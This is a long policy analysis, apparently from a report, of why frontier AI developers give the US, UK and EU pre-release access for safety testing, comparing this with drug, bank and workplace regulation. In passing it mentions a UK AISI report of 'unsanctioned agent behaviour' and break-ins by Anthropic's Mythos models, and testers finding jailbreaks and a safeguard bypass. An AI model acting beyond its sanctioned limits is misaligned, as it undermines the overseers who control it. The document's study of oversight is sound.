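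Chip export licences are easier to use against a single company. A developer that wants to build data centres in certain foreign countries, or a supplier building them on its behalf, needs the Commerce Department's permission to ship advanced chips there. The government has already bargained over such licences with Nvidia and AMD, which agreed in August 2025 to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for permission to sell there.

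That case shows officials will attach unusual conditions to a licence. But the two chipmakers paid money, and neither had to put pressure on a developer. Chip licences would also have little effect on many of Anthropic's plans. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* describes reported deals for capacity in Texas, through the cloud company Lambda, and in West Virginia, through Nscale. Neither site needs a chip export licence.

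Many of the best chips come from Taiwan, so tariffs could raise their price for American sites. In August 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on imported semiconductors and said he would exempt companies that were building in the United States. Officials could design a similar exemption to reward developers that cooperate on testing. However, a tariff is a clumsy way to punish one developer, because the chips in a rented data centre usually belong to a supplier that also serves other customers.

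The published accounts of the Pentagon dispute and the Fable ban do not describe officials threatening to hold up a permit, a grid connection or a chip shipment. Officials had faster tools. An export-control directive took a model off the market in hours, but delaying a building permit might not hurt the developer for a year or more. A private threat would be hard to detect, so it remains possible that developers worry about their building plans when they answer a request to test a model.

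### Whether partners can protect a developer

Partners that have invested billions in a developer seem to have good reason to protect it, but a large investment doesn't guarantee their support. Microsoft's brief and the money that Google and Amazon invested in the spring suggest that partners will back a developer. However, Amazon, which kept Claude on sale in March, gave officials a damaging report about it in June.

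The two cases differed in what the partner stood to lose. The contractor ban threatened the partners' own business, so Microsoft was also protecting itself when it defended Anthropic. The warning about Fable temporarily put a model at risk but left Amazon's cloud business intact. A developer can probably expect more help from its partners against a broad measure that harms them too than against a narrow one aimed at a single product.

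Anthropic has also tried to avoid depending on one supplier. It runs its work on four families of chips and, as Forlini reports, has spent years on software that assigns each task to a suitable one. This reduces any single partner's power, but Anthropic told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times. It also has more demand than it can serve, so it has no idle capacity to use if a supplier leaves.

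Having several suppliers protects a developer much less against government pressure than against an ordinary business dispute. If each of three suppliers had an independent 10% chance of dropping the developer for its own reasons, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. But a single order to federal contractors could affect all three at once, so a 10% chance of such an order being issued and obeyed would mean a 10% chance of losing all three. Anthropic's three cloud partners and SpaceX are all federal contractors. Smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda may be less exposed, but they cannot replace Google or Amazon.

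Anthropic is now trying to rely less on the cloud companies through a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it will lease equipment in data centres that other firms build and manage for it. Hold-up theory predicts that a company afraid of being trapped would spend money this way, but Anthropic said it was acting because the cloud companies compete with it and the new arrangement should save money in the long run. A company with no fear of the government would have the same reasons, so the plan is weak evidence that Anthropic complies out of fear.

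SpaceXAI is the supplier most likely to give officials leverage over Anthropic. It competes with Anthropic, and its parent, SpaceX, depends on good relations with federal agencies. Either side can cancel the contracts with 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in January and March 2027. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic could ask SpaceX to cancel, and SpaceX could do so without breaking a contract or giving a political reason.

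This would cost SpaceX a lot of money, however. One customer provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, and IBTimes UK, citing Bloomberg, reports that the customer was Anthropic. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. In November Elon Musk said Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts. SpaceX might find other tenants while computing power is scarce, but it has no obvious wish to lose this one.

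The government can't use a compute provider to pressure a developer that owns its data centres, but it can pressure the developer directly. Google and SpaceX are federal contractors, so officials can threaten their contracts. They also need even more land, power and equipment than a developer that rents, so slow regulators can do a lot of harm to their expansion. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, more than seven times what it had in September, and he named power, cooling and electrical equipment as the main constraints.

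The 2026 cases therefore only weakly support the idea that compute partners make developers comply. Amazon's warning helped change Anthropic's conduct, but the change came after a government order. The threat to contractors did not make Anthropic give up its limits, and there is no public evidence that officials have used permits, power or chips to obtain access to a model. When the administration wanted OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the commerce secretary spoke directly to Sam Altman. Officials have little need to work through a supplier when they can reach a chief executive themselves and have just shut down a competitor's product.

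## How firms treat governments with less hold over them

Howard Lutnick could warn Sam Altman about a launch twelve days after ordering a competitor's models off the market. No British minister has comparable power. Britain has no law that makes a developer share a model, and it cannot stop an American company from selling one in other countries. If companies grant access mainly because the government asking for it could hurt them, Britain should get less access than the United States. The prediction for the European Union is less clear, because it has more legal power over developers than either country but no say over what American companies may export.

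### Britain's slow start

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers supported state testing of the next generation of models. The same month, Britain set up the body now called UK AISI. The companies' promises were not legally binding, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

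Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the British AI Safety Institute test a model before release, despite their commitments. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The dependence view predicts this preference for the stronger government. But companies may also have held back because the British institute was only a few months old and had not yet shown that it could find anything useful.

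Access then became more regular, though with lapses:

| Model | Release | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Before release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | After release |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Before release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026, to selected US organisations | None before release |
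| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Before release |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced September 30, 2026, with restricted access | Testing under way by October 12 |

In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before, partly because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Time magazine reported that Google had given UK AISI the model only after its release. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Later that year, it gave the institute Gemini 3 before release. The criticism may have contributed to that decision, but nobody had threatened Google with a penalty.

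The public record probably makes access look more complete than it is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access as Google did for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May a minister told the House of Commons that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief, which republishes parliamentary debates. "Engaged" could mean anything from a full test to a few meetings. Ministers and companies have more reason to publicise a successful test than a refusal, so xAI and Meta in particular may have given Britain much less than the table suggests.

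### Why developers gave access without a threat

Britain could have threatened to pass a law. Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In Segerson and Miceli's model, such a threat can persuade companies to make a voluntary agreement. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said in November that the institute still had no power to compel access and relied on developers' goodwill. If companies had cooperated mainly to prevent legislation, they should have become less helpful as the law failed to appear, but they gave access to more models.

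Companies might still want to protect the voluntary system. Britain has tried to play a different role from Brussels, which NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes as having "aggressively regulated" technology. A developer that prefers the British approach has a reason to show that it works, and some British politicians have been pressing for stricter rules. This puts some pressure on companies, though much less than an export ban would.

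Britain has other small holds over the companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed memoranda with the British government in 2025 that covered using AI in public services, so both could hope for government contracts. These ties might explain why a company would be polite to British officials, but they hardly explain why Anthropic handed over completely unprotected models, because the damage from a theft could far exceed anything Britain was likely to spend.

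The access is easier to explain by what the institute offers. Its testers had repeatedly found flaws that developers wanted to fix, and it had become the best-funded government body of its kind. Under both the mutual-benefit view and the shared-aim view, companies would give such a tester access to their models even if it could not punish them.

Britain may have gained some of its access because of its close relationship with the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart when giving the two companies feedback. The two governments had agreed in April 2024 to develop safety tests together, so a company that let the British test its model that year was also helping a project that the White House supported. For two years, the companies could please both governments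 at once, so their behaviour showed little about what they would do if the two disagreed.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. UK AISI was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the model's safety, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Legal power would have favored the European Commission, which already had a law on such models, over Britain, which had none. Anthropic most likely chose UK AISI because it had a skilled team ready to work. UK AISI published its evaluation within a week and warned that the model could break into critical infrastructure previously considered secure.

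### When Washington asked companies to wait

Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which it launched on September 1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Less than three months earlier, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

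Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times report, quotes a British government source who feared that the institute would stop getting the newest models altogether. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that Anthropic had acted at the request of the American administration. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment in August of what losing access to the latest models would mean for Britain.

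Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, was calmer in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as writing that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

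De Zoete's letter shows that Anthropic had not singled out UK AISI. But he needed the companies' goodwill and would have had little to gain from criticising Anthropic in public. He also did not explain why a company would exclude a government tester it had previously trusted with more sensitive material.

The likely explanation is the White House's request that American officials test new models before UK AISI did, which Politico reported on September 24. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The American official who defended the request had called it existing policy, but Bloomberg called it a change of policy (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, in Business Standard).

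Bloomberg's description is consistent with Britain's early access to Fable and Mythos. If American testers had usually gone first anyway, companies could have followed an informal order for months without denying Britain anything. OpenAI may have done this with Astra. Mythos 5.1 is different because the British had not received it when Anthropic delivered it to American customers. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad, which suggests it did not think it could safely decide this alone.

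The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, CNA reported. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous until someone fixes them, and each additional party with access raises the risk of a leak. A company that shared this concern might have agreed to a short delay even if it did not fear punishment. The concern seems a weaker reason to exclude an allied government's specialists after American companies had begun using the model, because UK AISI could have helped find the same flaws.

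Other explanations for Anthropic's behaviour are weaker. Anthropic might have resented UK AISI's recent report on what the institute called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but the company had itself disclosed its models' break-ins, and its statement about the launch excluded everyone outside the United States. The institute had not become less skilled, and Anthropic was still calling for outside testing that month. The main change since Anthropic shared Fable was in the American government's attitude to foreign access. Since then, officials had barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

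Mythos 5.1 is therefore the best single piece of evidence that dependence on Washington can override a developer's other reasons for granting access. Anthropic need not have been very frightened, though, because a very small risk is enough to end cooperation that brings only a modest gain. Suppose a British test costs a developer $10 million and produces findings worth $15 million. The developer gains $5 million by agreeing, even though Britain cannot punish it for refusing. Now suppose the White House objects, and the developer thinks going ahead might bring an 18-day ban costing $900 million, as in the earlier invented cases. Sharing the model stops being worthwhile once it raises the chance of a ban by about 0.6 percentage points ($5 million divided by $900 million).

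### How Britain got its access back

Britain regained access by lobbying the American government as well as the companies. On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind, and Narayan announced the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He had worked with the American government and the labs for weeks to keep British access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The effort included talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

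Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, which matches the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, since the model had been in use for 40 days by October 11, and it is unclear whether Britain ever received it. Narayan did not list everything the institute was testing, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

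Companies kept working with UK AISI after Washington relented, though Britain still could not penalise them for stopping. On December 1 the institute published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that both solved the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack, which had taken five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The institute ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks, so OpenAI had probably given it more access than ordinary customers get.

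These later tests fit the mutual-benefit and shared-aim views better than a simple dependence view. Together with Mythos 5.1, they suggest that the companies want British testing but will not defend it if that means quarrelling with Washington. This makes British access easy to interrupt. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long it would last, he replied, according to NDTV Profit, that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether any arrangement will endure.

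Britain could still learn something without the companies' help, because anyone can test a model whose developer has published its weights. The AI Security Institute has found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held and British testers lost all special access, they could still study a given level of hacking ability, but only several months after closed models reached it, when attackers might already have it.

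Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to strengthen testing. He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, and his principles for it include independent verification of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He set out the principles on November 30, two days after speaking to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. But Trump had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and an agreement without the United States would leave the companies with the same choice they had in September.

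### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union relies on law rather than voluntary cooperation. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require developers to let the Commission test every model before release.

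A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a developer normally has to bring in independent outside evaluators, and it gives the Commission's AI Office a written report on the model's risks around the time of release.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

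The Commission has said that companies that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it and will have less paperwork, while other companies have to prove compliance in their own way and may face more requests for information. The Act also lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore reduces both the chance of an investigation and the likely penalty, and it takes little extra work for a developer that already does most of what the code requires.

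Meta's refusal fits poorly with a simple version of the dependence view. The company earns a great deal from European advertising and has paid large European fines, so it had more to lose in the EU than Anthropic did. But declining to sign was legal, and Meta remained subject to the same Act either way. It may have preferred extra scrutiny to extra commitments. It could also expect sympathy from Washington, where Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

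xAI's partial signature could reflect a real interest in safety, because that was the only chapter it accepted. It could equally reflect a dislike of rules on copyright, which might limit the data it used for training.

### Whether the threat of fines changed anything

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. It can also obtain access to a model and evaluate it if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

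For a large developer, the first of these limits, 3% of revenue, is the one that matters. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, and 3% of that is roughly $1 billion, about five times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. A fine for a first offence would probably be much lower. It would also come after an investigation in which the company could defend itself, whereas the American order against Fable took effect within hours.

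The companies' behaviour did not visibly change in August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Most had signed the code a year earlier. This may not have been voluntary cooperation, because the law already set the date when fines would begin, and a sensible company would have prepared for it. If companies adjusted gradually over the preceding year, the prospect of fines could have affected them without causing a visible change in August.

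In October 2026 Google published *Gemini 4 Argon*, a safety and security report with sections on independent external testing. The European code calls for this kind of work, so the threat of a fine may have encouraged it. But Google had published a similar report for Gemini 3 in November 2025, before any fine was possible, and it was already letting UK AISI test its models.

European law may also have helped Britain get access. The code expects developers to use qualified outside evaluators, so a test by UK AISI could help a signatory show that it had kept its European commitments. Some of the access Britain received after the summer of 2025 may therefore be partly due to EU pressure, though no company has given this as its reason.

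The Commission's powers may not reach the most dangerous models, because the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. A developer that offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, largely avoids it. European law also could not keep Fable online in June. The Commission warned then that security measures should not discriminate against partners, but it could not make Anthropic serve European customers against an American order.

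### How far the comparison goes

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it legally require a test before release? | No | No | Not as a routine step |
| What can it do to a company that refuses? | Use other powers, such as export controls | Very little under current law | Demand access to a model on its market, fine the company or restrict the model |
| Access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
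| Access to Mythos 5.1 at launch | Available to selected US organisations | No | No |

Britain had the least formal legal power but did better than the European Union, which had the most, so the ranking does not follow legal power. It matches practical control over American companies in one respect, because only the United States could interrupt another government's access.

UK AISI's growing skill is the main confounding factor in Britain's case. The institute learned to find serious flaws in the same years that companies began giving it more models and the models became more dangerous. Its skill made access more useful both to companies worried about revenue and to those worried about catastrophe, so the British record does not distinguish between the two motives. It is also impossible to tell how much of Europe's weaker access to Mythos Preview was due to a less experienced testing team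 and how much to the companies' wariness of a regulator. A finding that helps a developer repair its safeguards could also give the Commission evidence for a fine.

The case for dependence rests on even fewer observations. Mythos 5.1 is the only case with good evidence that a company had to choose between the two governments, and neither Anthropic nor the White House has explained what happened between them before the launch. If a developer gave UK AISI a model while the US government was still asking it to wait, that would be strong evidence against the dependence view, but no developer is publicly known to have done so.

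## Why firms in other regulated industries follow requests they could refuse

The AI disputes of 2026 involve a handful of companies and very few requests burdensome enough to show why a company complies. Banks, drug makers and pesticide manufacturers have dealt with American regulators for decades, and they also often do things that officials cannot require. Researchers have asked people in these industries why, and have counted how often firms object.

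### Guidance that firms treat as law

Federal agencies publish a lot of guidance explaining how they plan to use their discretion or how they read the law. An agency that wants to bind companies normally has to propose a rule and consider public comments. It can skip those steps when it issues guidance, because guidance is supposed to be only advice. Critics have long complained that companies have to follow it anyway, much as Dean Ball complained that the voluntary testing programme was really a licensing system.

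For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo investigated this complaint by interviewing 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. They were experts in eight fields: the environment, food and drugs, workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, federal health programmes and banking. About a quarter worked for agencies, almost half worked in industry, and most of the rest worked for nonprofits or unions. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 had once been agency officials.

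Parrillo found that companies often faced overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that it varied widely between fields. The pressure was strong where companies needed an agency's approval, where the agency monitored them continuously, where they employed compliance specialists, and where later enforcement could hurt them badly. Where these conditions were weak, companies often ignored guidance. He also found that officials rarely set out to coerce anyone. Most of the pressure came from powers that Congress had given the agencies for other reasons.

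The study is better at explaining why companies comply than at measuring how often they do. Parrillo started with well-connected people and asked them whom else to interview, so his sample was not representative. Nearly half of the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while between 5 and 15 were banking experts. A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, still called in-depth interviews a good match for a subject as informal as guidance.

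### When a company needs approval to sell

Drug makers can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. A former senior official told Parrillo that the way to get approval was to find out what the agency wanted, then "do it and don't argue". Companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on studies designed to satisfy the FDA's guidance. According to a trade association official, they almost always follow even draft guidance when seeking approval.

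Needing approval puts more pressure on a company when the approval is valuable, the outcome is uncertain, a second attempt is expensive, or officials can delay their decision. Delay is an especially effective form of pressure. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until the EPA certifies its emissions, and a former EPA official said that a company could sue over a delay of about five years, but not over a delay of one or two years, which is enough to let a competitor get ahead. By contrast, a paper mill that applies on time to renew its emissions permit can keep operating under the old one while the agency decides, so it is freer to argue.

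An AI developer legally has even more freedom than the paper mill, because it needs no permit. But by late June 2026 OpenAI had reason to think it needed approval in practice. Its new model was extremely valuable, the government kept its threshold for a dangerous model secret, and an export ban had no fixed end date. Still, a developer can try again faster than a drug maker, which may lose years if it runs the wrong clinical trial. Anthropic satisfied officials within 18 days by training a new filter for a model it had already built.

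An office with few staff can have this kind of influence. A lawyer who represents pesticide makers told Parrillo that the EPA's pesticide office had even less enforcement capacity, relative to its task, than the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety. Companies still worked closely with the pesticide office because they could not sell a product without registering it. CAISI could therefore have a great deal of influence over developers despite its small budget if senior officials treated its tests as a condition for launching a model.

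The EPA's pesticide office loses much of its influence after it registers a product. It reviews most registrations only every 15 years and must go through a lengthy proceeding to cancel one. An EPA official said a manufacturer that already had its registration could answer a request with "thanks, we're not interested".

Anthropic was in a similar position on June 12, when it declined to withdraw a model it was already selling. But the Commerce Department could act within hours, so having a product on the market protected Anthropic much less than it would protect a pesticide maker.

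### Why drug makers agree to recalls

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices and some other products, but it has no general power to order recalls of medicines. It usually asks the manufacturer to recall the drug, and the manufacturer usually agrees. In June 2017 the agency asked Endo to stop selling Opana ER, an opioid painkiller that people were crushing and injecting. Endo maintained that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks when patients took it as intended, but it agreed the following month to stop selling it.

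A manufacturer that refuses an FDA request to recall a drug can expect the agency to warn the public, ask a court to seize the drug or begin withdrawing its approval. It can also expect lawsuits from patients who are harmed after the warning. Some manufacturers would recall a dangerous drug without being asked. A recall is therefore weak evidence that a company fears its regulator in particular.

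Parrillo's interviews give better evidence that future approvals matter. A former senior FDA lawyer said that a company with, say, thirty approved drugs could not risk getting "crosswise" with the agency over one small issue. In a case where the request itself did not involve an approval, the FDA used guidance to persuade makers of antibiotics for farm animals to stop promoting them for faster growth. An official at a public interest organisation said the companies complied partly because they expected a binding rule, but also because they had to deal with the FDA repeatedly on other matters, including approvals.

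Similarly, an AI developer might agree to an optional test because it expects to need officials' goodwill for its next model. Frontier developers release models every few months, so a damaged relationship with officials would soon affect them.

Some drug makers do resist. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth, after a follow-up trial failed to confirm that it worked. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. The manufacturer had a good reason to refuse because the hearing procedure let it keep selling the drug during the dispute. Anthropic had no such procedure and lost its product the same day.

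The Makena case doesn't show how often companies refuse requests, and neither do lists of recalls, which leave out the products that companies kept on the market.

Companies may also overestimate the danger of annoying the FDA. Several of Parrillo's interviewees said fears of retaliation were exaggerated. One former official said the scientists who review new drugs might not know about a company's dispute with another part of the agency. But companies act on the risk they perceive, so a developer that did not believe David Sacks when he denied that the Pentagon dispute was linked to the ban on Fable would be more careful with both departments.

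### Goodwill as insurance

Banks have especially close relationships with their regulators. Examiners from each agency typically inspect a bank's records and interview its staff every one to three years, and the largest banks have examiners on site all year. A poor examination result can make it harder for a bank to get permission for a merger or a new branch.

Banking rules are so complicated that a bank will almost inevitably break some of them. A former senior Federal Reserve official, who later advised banks, told Parrillo that a bank should therefore convince examiners that its mistakes were honest. If an examiner asked about guidance, the bank should never reply that it was "only guidance". A bank that followed optional advice could hope for more lenient treatment when something else went wrong.

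This kind of insurance makes sense only if complying costs the firm little. Another interviewee, who had worked in consumer finance, thought a business line worth $10 million or $20 million was not worth fighting the regulator over, but one worth $100 million might be.

Some statistical evidence suggests that companies benefit from a regulator's goodwill. Parrillo cites a study of environmental permits in six states from 1990 to 1998, in which companies with fewer recorded violations got their permits faster. Another study, covering 1993 to 2003, found that companies that reported their own breaches of the Clean Air Act had fewer inspections afterwards. Both studies controlled for other differences between companies, but well-run companies may have had cleaner applications and lower risks in ways the researchers could not measure.

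Developers seem to need such insurance less, since few federal rules apply to their models. However, testers keep finding jailbreaks, so officials who want a reason to intervene can probably find one. A developer benefits if those officials trust it to fix the problem. Anthropic's promise to report serious jailbreaks promptly could build that trust, as self-reporting seems to have done for companies regulated by the EPA.

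The ban on Fable makes this insurance look less reliable. Anthropic had given officials access before the launch, but they still did not trust the company enough to let it keep the model online while it investigated the bypass.

### The employees who deal with regulators

A company's answer to a regulator also depends on which employees write it. Drug makers have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mostly by scientists and engineers, whose main job is to maintain the company's credibility with the FDA. Coleen Klasmeier, a lawyer who had worked at the agency, told Parrillo that these employees saw disagreement with the FDA as a failure, whereas lawyers saw argument as a normal way to reach a decision. When regulatory affairs staff write the answer, the company may never raise an objection that its lawyers think it could win.

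Compliance officers play a similar role in banks and health care companies. Many are not lawyers and do not care whether an instruction comes from a binding rule or from guidance. Their employers hired many of them because sentencing guidelines issued in 1991 rewarded compliance programmes and prosecutors often demanded such programmes in settlements.

Several of Parrillo's interviewees said that workplace safety specialists at large companies often knew more about safety than OSHA did, and so were more willing to question its guidance.

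Many employees at AI developers worry about the same dangers as government testers but know their company's models much better than most officials do. They could push the company to accept tests from a team that finds real flaws, but resist instructions they think are technically mistaken. Anthropic's long cooperation with government testers and its refusal to withdraw Fable are consistent with this. But nobody has published interviews like Parrillo's with the employees who handle these requests, so their influence is uncertain.

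### When firms ignore their regulator

OSHA is the clearest example of an agency whose guidance companies disregard. It does not approve anything in advance, and it has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit once every 70 to 140 years, depending on the estimate. Fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. A former OSHA regional official told Parrillo that the average construction company or manufacturer followed the agency's guidance "not at all", though large companies paid it more attention.

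An inspector general can exclude a hospital or doctor from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and from other federal health programmes, which may be enough to put them out of business. The office excludes about 3,000 to 4,000 people and companies a year. It rarely excludes hospitals, but three it excluded, in 2001, 2006 and 2013, closed quickly. One lawyer said that officials threatened exclusion in meetings and that "you can't tell" whether they were bluffing.

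AI developers resemble the hospitals much more than the construction companies. They cannot launch a model without officials noticing, and in 2026 the government used export controls and a supply-chain-risk designation against one of them. Parrillo also noted that a sanction can be so severe that an agency won't use it for fear of a political backlash. Officials might avoid a long ban on a leading American model for that reason, but a developer cannot be sure they will.

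Bad publicity can add to the damage. Parrillo reviewed research on how share prices react when an agency accuses a company of wrongdoing. After accusations of environmental violations, companies lost about as much market value as they later paid in penalties and settlements. In accounting fraud cases, they lost about seven times as much as they paid, apparently because investors and customers no longer trusted them.

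A warning that a model is insecure also matters to people who do business with the developer, so it could cost the developer far more than the official penalty. Anthropic has claimed that its dispute with the Pentagon disrupted talks with financial institutions, which is consistent with this.

| Source of pressure | Drug makers | Banks | Most employers under OSHA | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
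| Need for approval | To sell each new drug | To merge or expand | None | None in law, but some in practice since June 2026 |
| Repeated contact | Frequent | Frequent | Rare | Frequent |
| Staff who favour compliance | Regulatory affairs departments | Compliance officers | Few outside large companies | Safety teams, who may know more than officials |
| Costly enforcement | Warning letters, seizures and lawsuits | Limits on growth, and rarely closure | Usually small fines | Export controls and designations |

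### Why banks rarely appeal

A bank that disagrees with its examiners can appeal. A 1994 law requires each federal regulator of banks or credit unions to offer an independent appeal within the agency. Hill (2015), in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong*, collected the results of these appeals through 2012 from published decisions, freedom-of-information requests and interviews with senior officials.

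| Regulator | Type of appeal | Decisions by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | To its ombudsman | 157 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | To its appeals committee | 63 |
| Federal Reserve | All known appeals, with 1995–2000 missing | 25 |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | To its review committee | 6 |

These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of institutions the regulators examined every year. The OCC's ombudsman decided 21 appeals in 1994, 2 in 2004 and 9 in 2012. The OCC supervised 1,783 banks at the end of 2012, so the ombudsman decided about one appeal that year for every 200 banks.

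Hill concluded that institutions seldom won appeals. The credit union regulator's committee had overturned only one decision, which concerned a $5,000 grant. Banks did better in the 11 known appeals to the OCC's deputy comptrollers, who oversee examinations. Two succeeded fully, two partly, six failed, and the bank withdrew the other. But the OCC's list was probably incomplete, and 11 cases are too few for a reliable success rate.

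Surveys by trade associations suggest that firms can be unhappy with their examinations and still not appeal, although the credit union regulator's executive director thought the small number of appeals showed that the system was working. In a 2011 survey with more than 1,000 responses, over 30% of banks were dissatisfied with their latest examination. In a 2010 survey of credit unions, 21% said they had wanted to appeal but had not done so. Two-thirds of those, or about 14% of all respondents, gave fear of retaliation as a reason, and almost as many thought an appeal would make no difference.

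Hill acknowledged that dissatisfied institutions may have been more likely to answer. The associations that ran the surveys also represent the companies that regulators examine. Even so, far more institutions reported being unhappy than appealed. The surveys also suggest that fear only partly explains why so few appealed, because a company has little reason to risk a quarrel over an appeal it expects to lose.

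Many disagreements never reach a formal appeal. Credit Union Watch's *Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* (2014), a blog post about an earlier draft of Hill's paper, reports that credit unions contacted the regulator's regional offices 140 times between 2002 and 2012. The review committee issued only six decisions over a longer period. AI companies may also negotiate over many requests in private, so they probably object more often than the few public refusals suggest.

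The OCC has tried to reassure banks that they can appeal safely. Its ombudsman contacts each bank that appeals 60 days after the decision and again after its next examination to ask about retaliation. He can also recommend that different examiners conduct that examination. The ombudsman told Hill that he had referred a few complaints to the inspector general. There is little evidence that retaliation was common, but banks might be afraid to report it.

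### Banks' recent challenges

Banks have become more openly critical of their supervisors in recent years. In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Federal Reserve over its annual stress tests. Trade associations can complain without exposing any one member to retaliation. Parrillo interviewed an executive at a medical device maker who sometimes followed FDA guidance while anonymously seeking changes to it through one.

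ABA Banking Journal (2025) complained that the FDIC's appeals committee consisted of senior officials, many of whom were involved in supervision. The same month, Tahyar (2025) told a House committee that there were no overall studies of whether bank supervision worked and no good data on how it worked in practice. If that is true of bank supervision, which involves thousands of examinations a year, it is unsurprising that outsiders know so little about CAISI's work.

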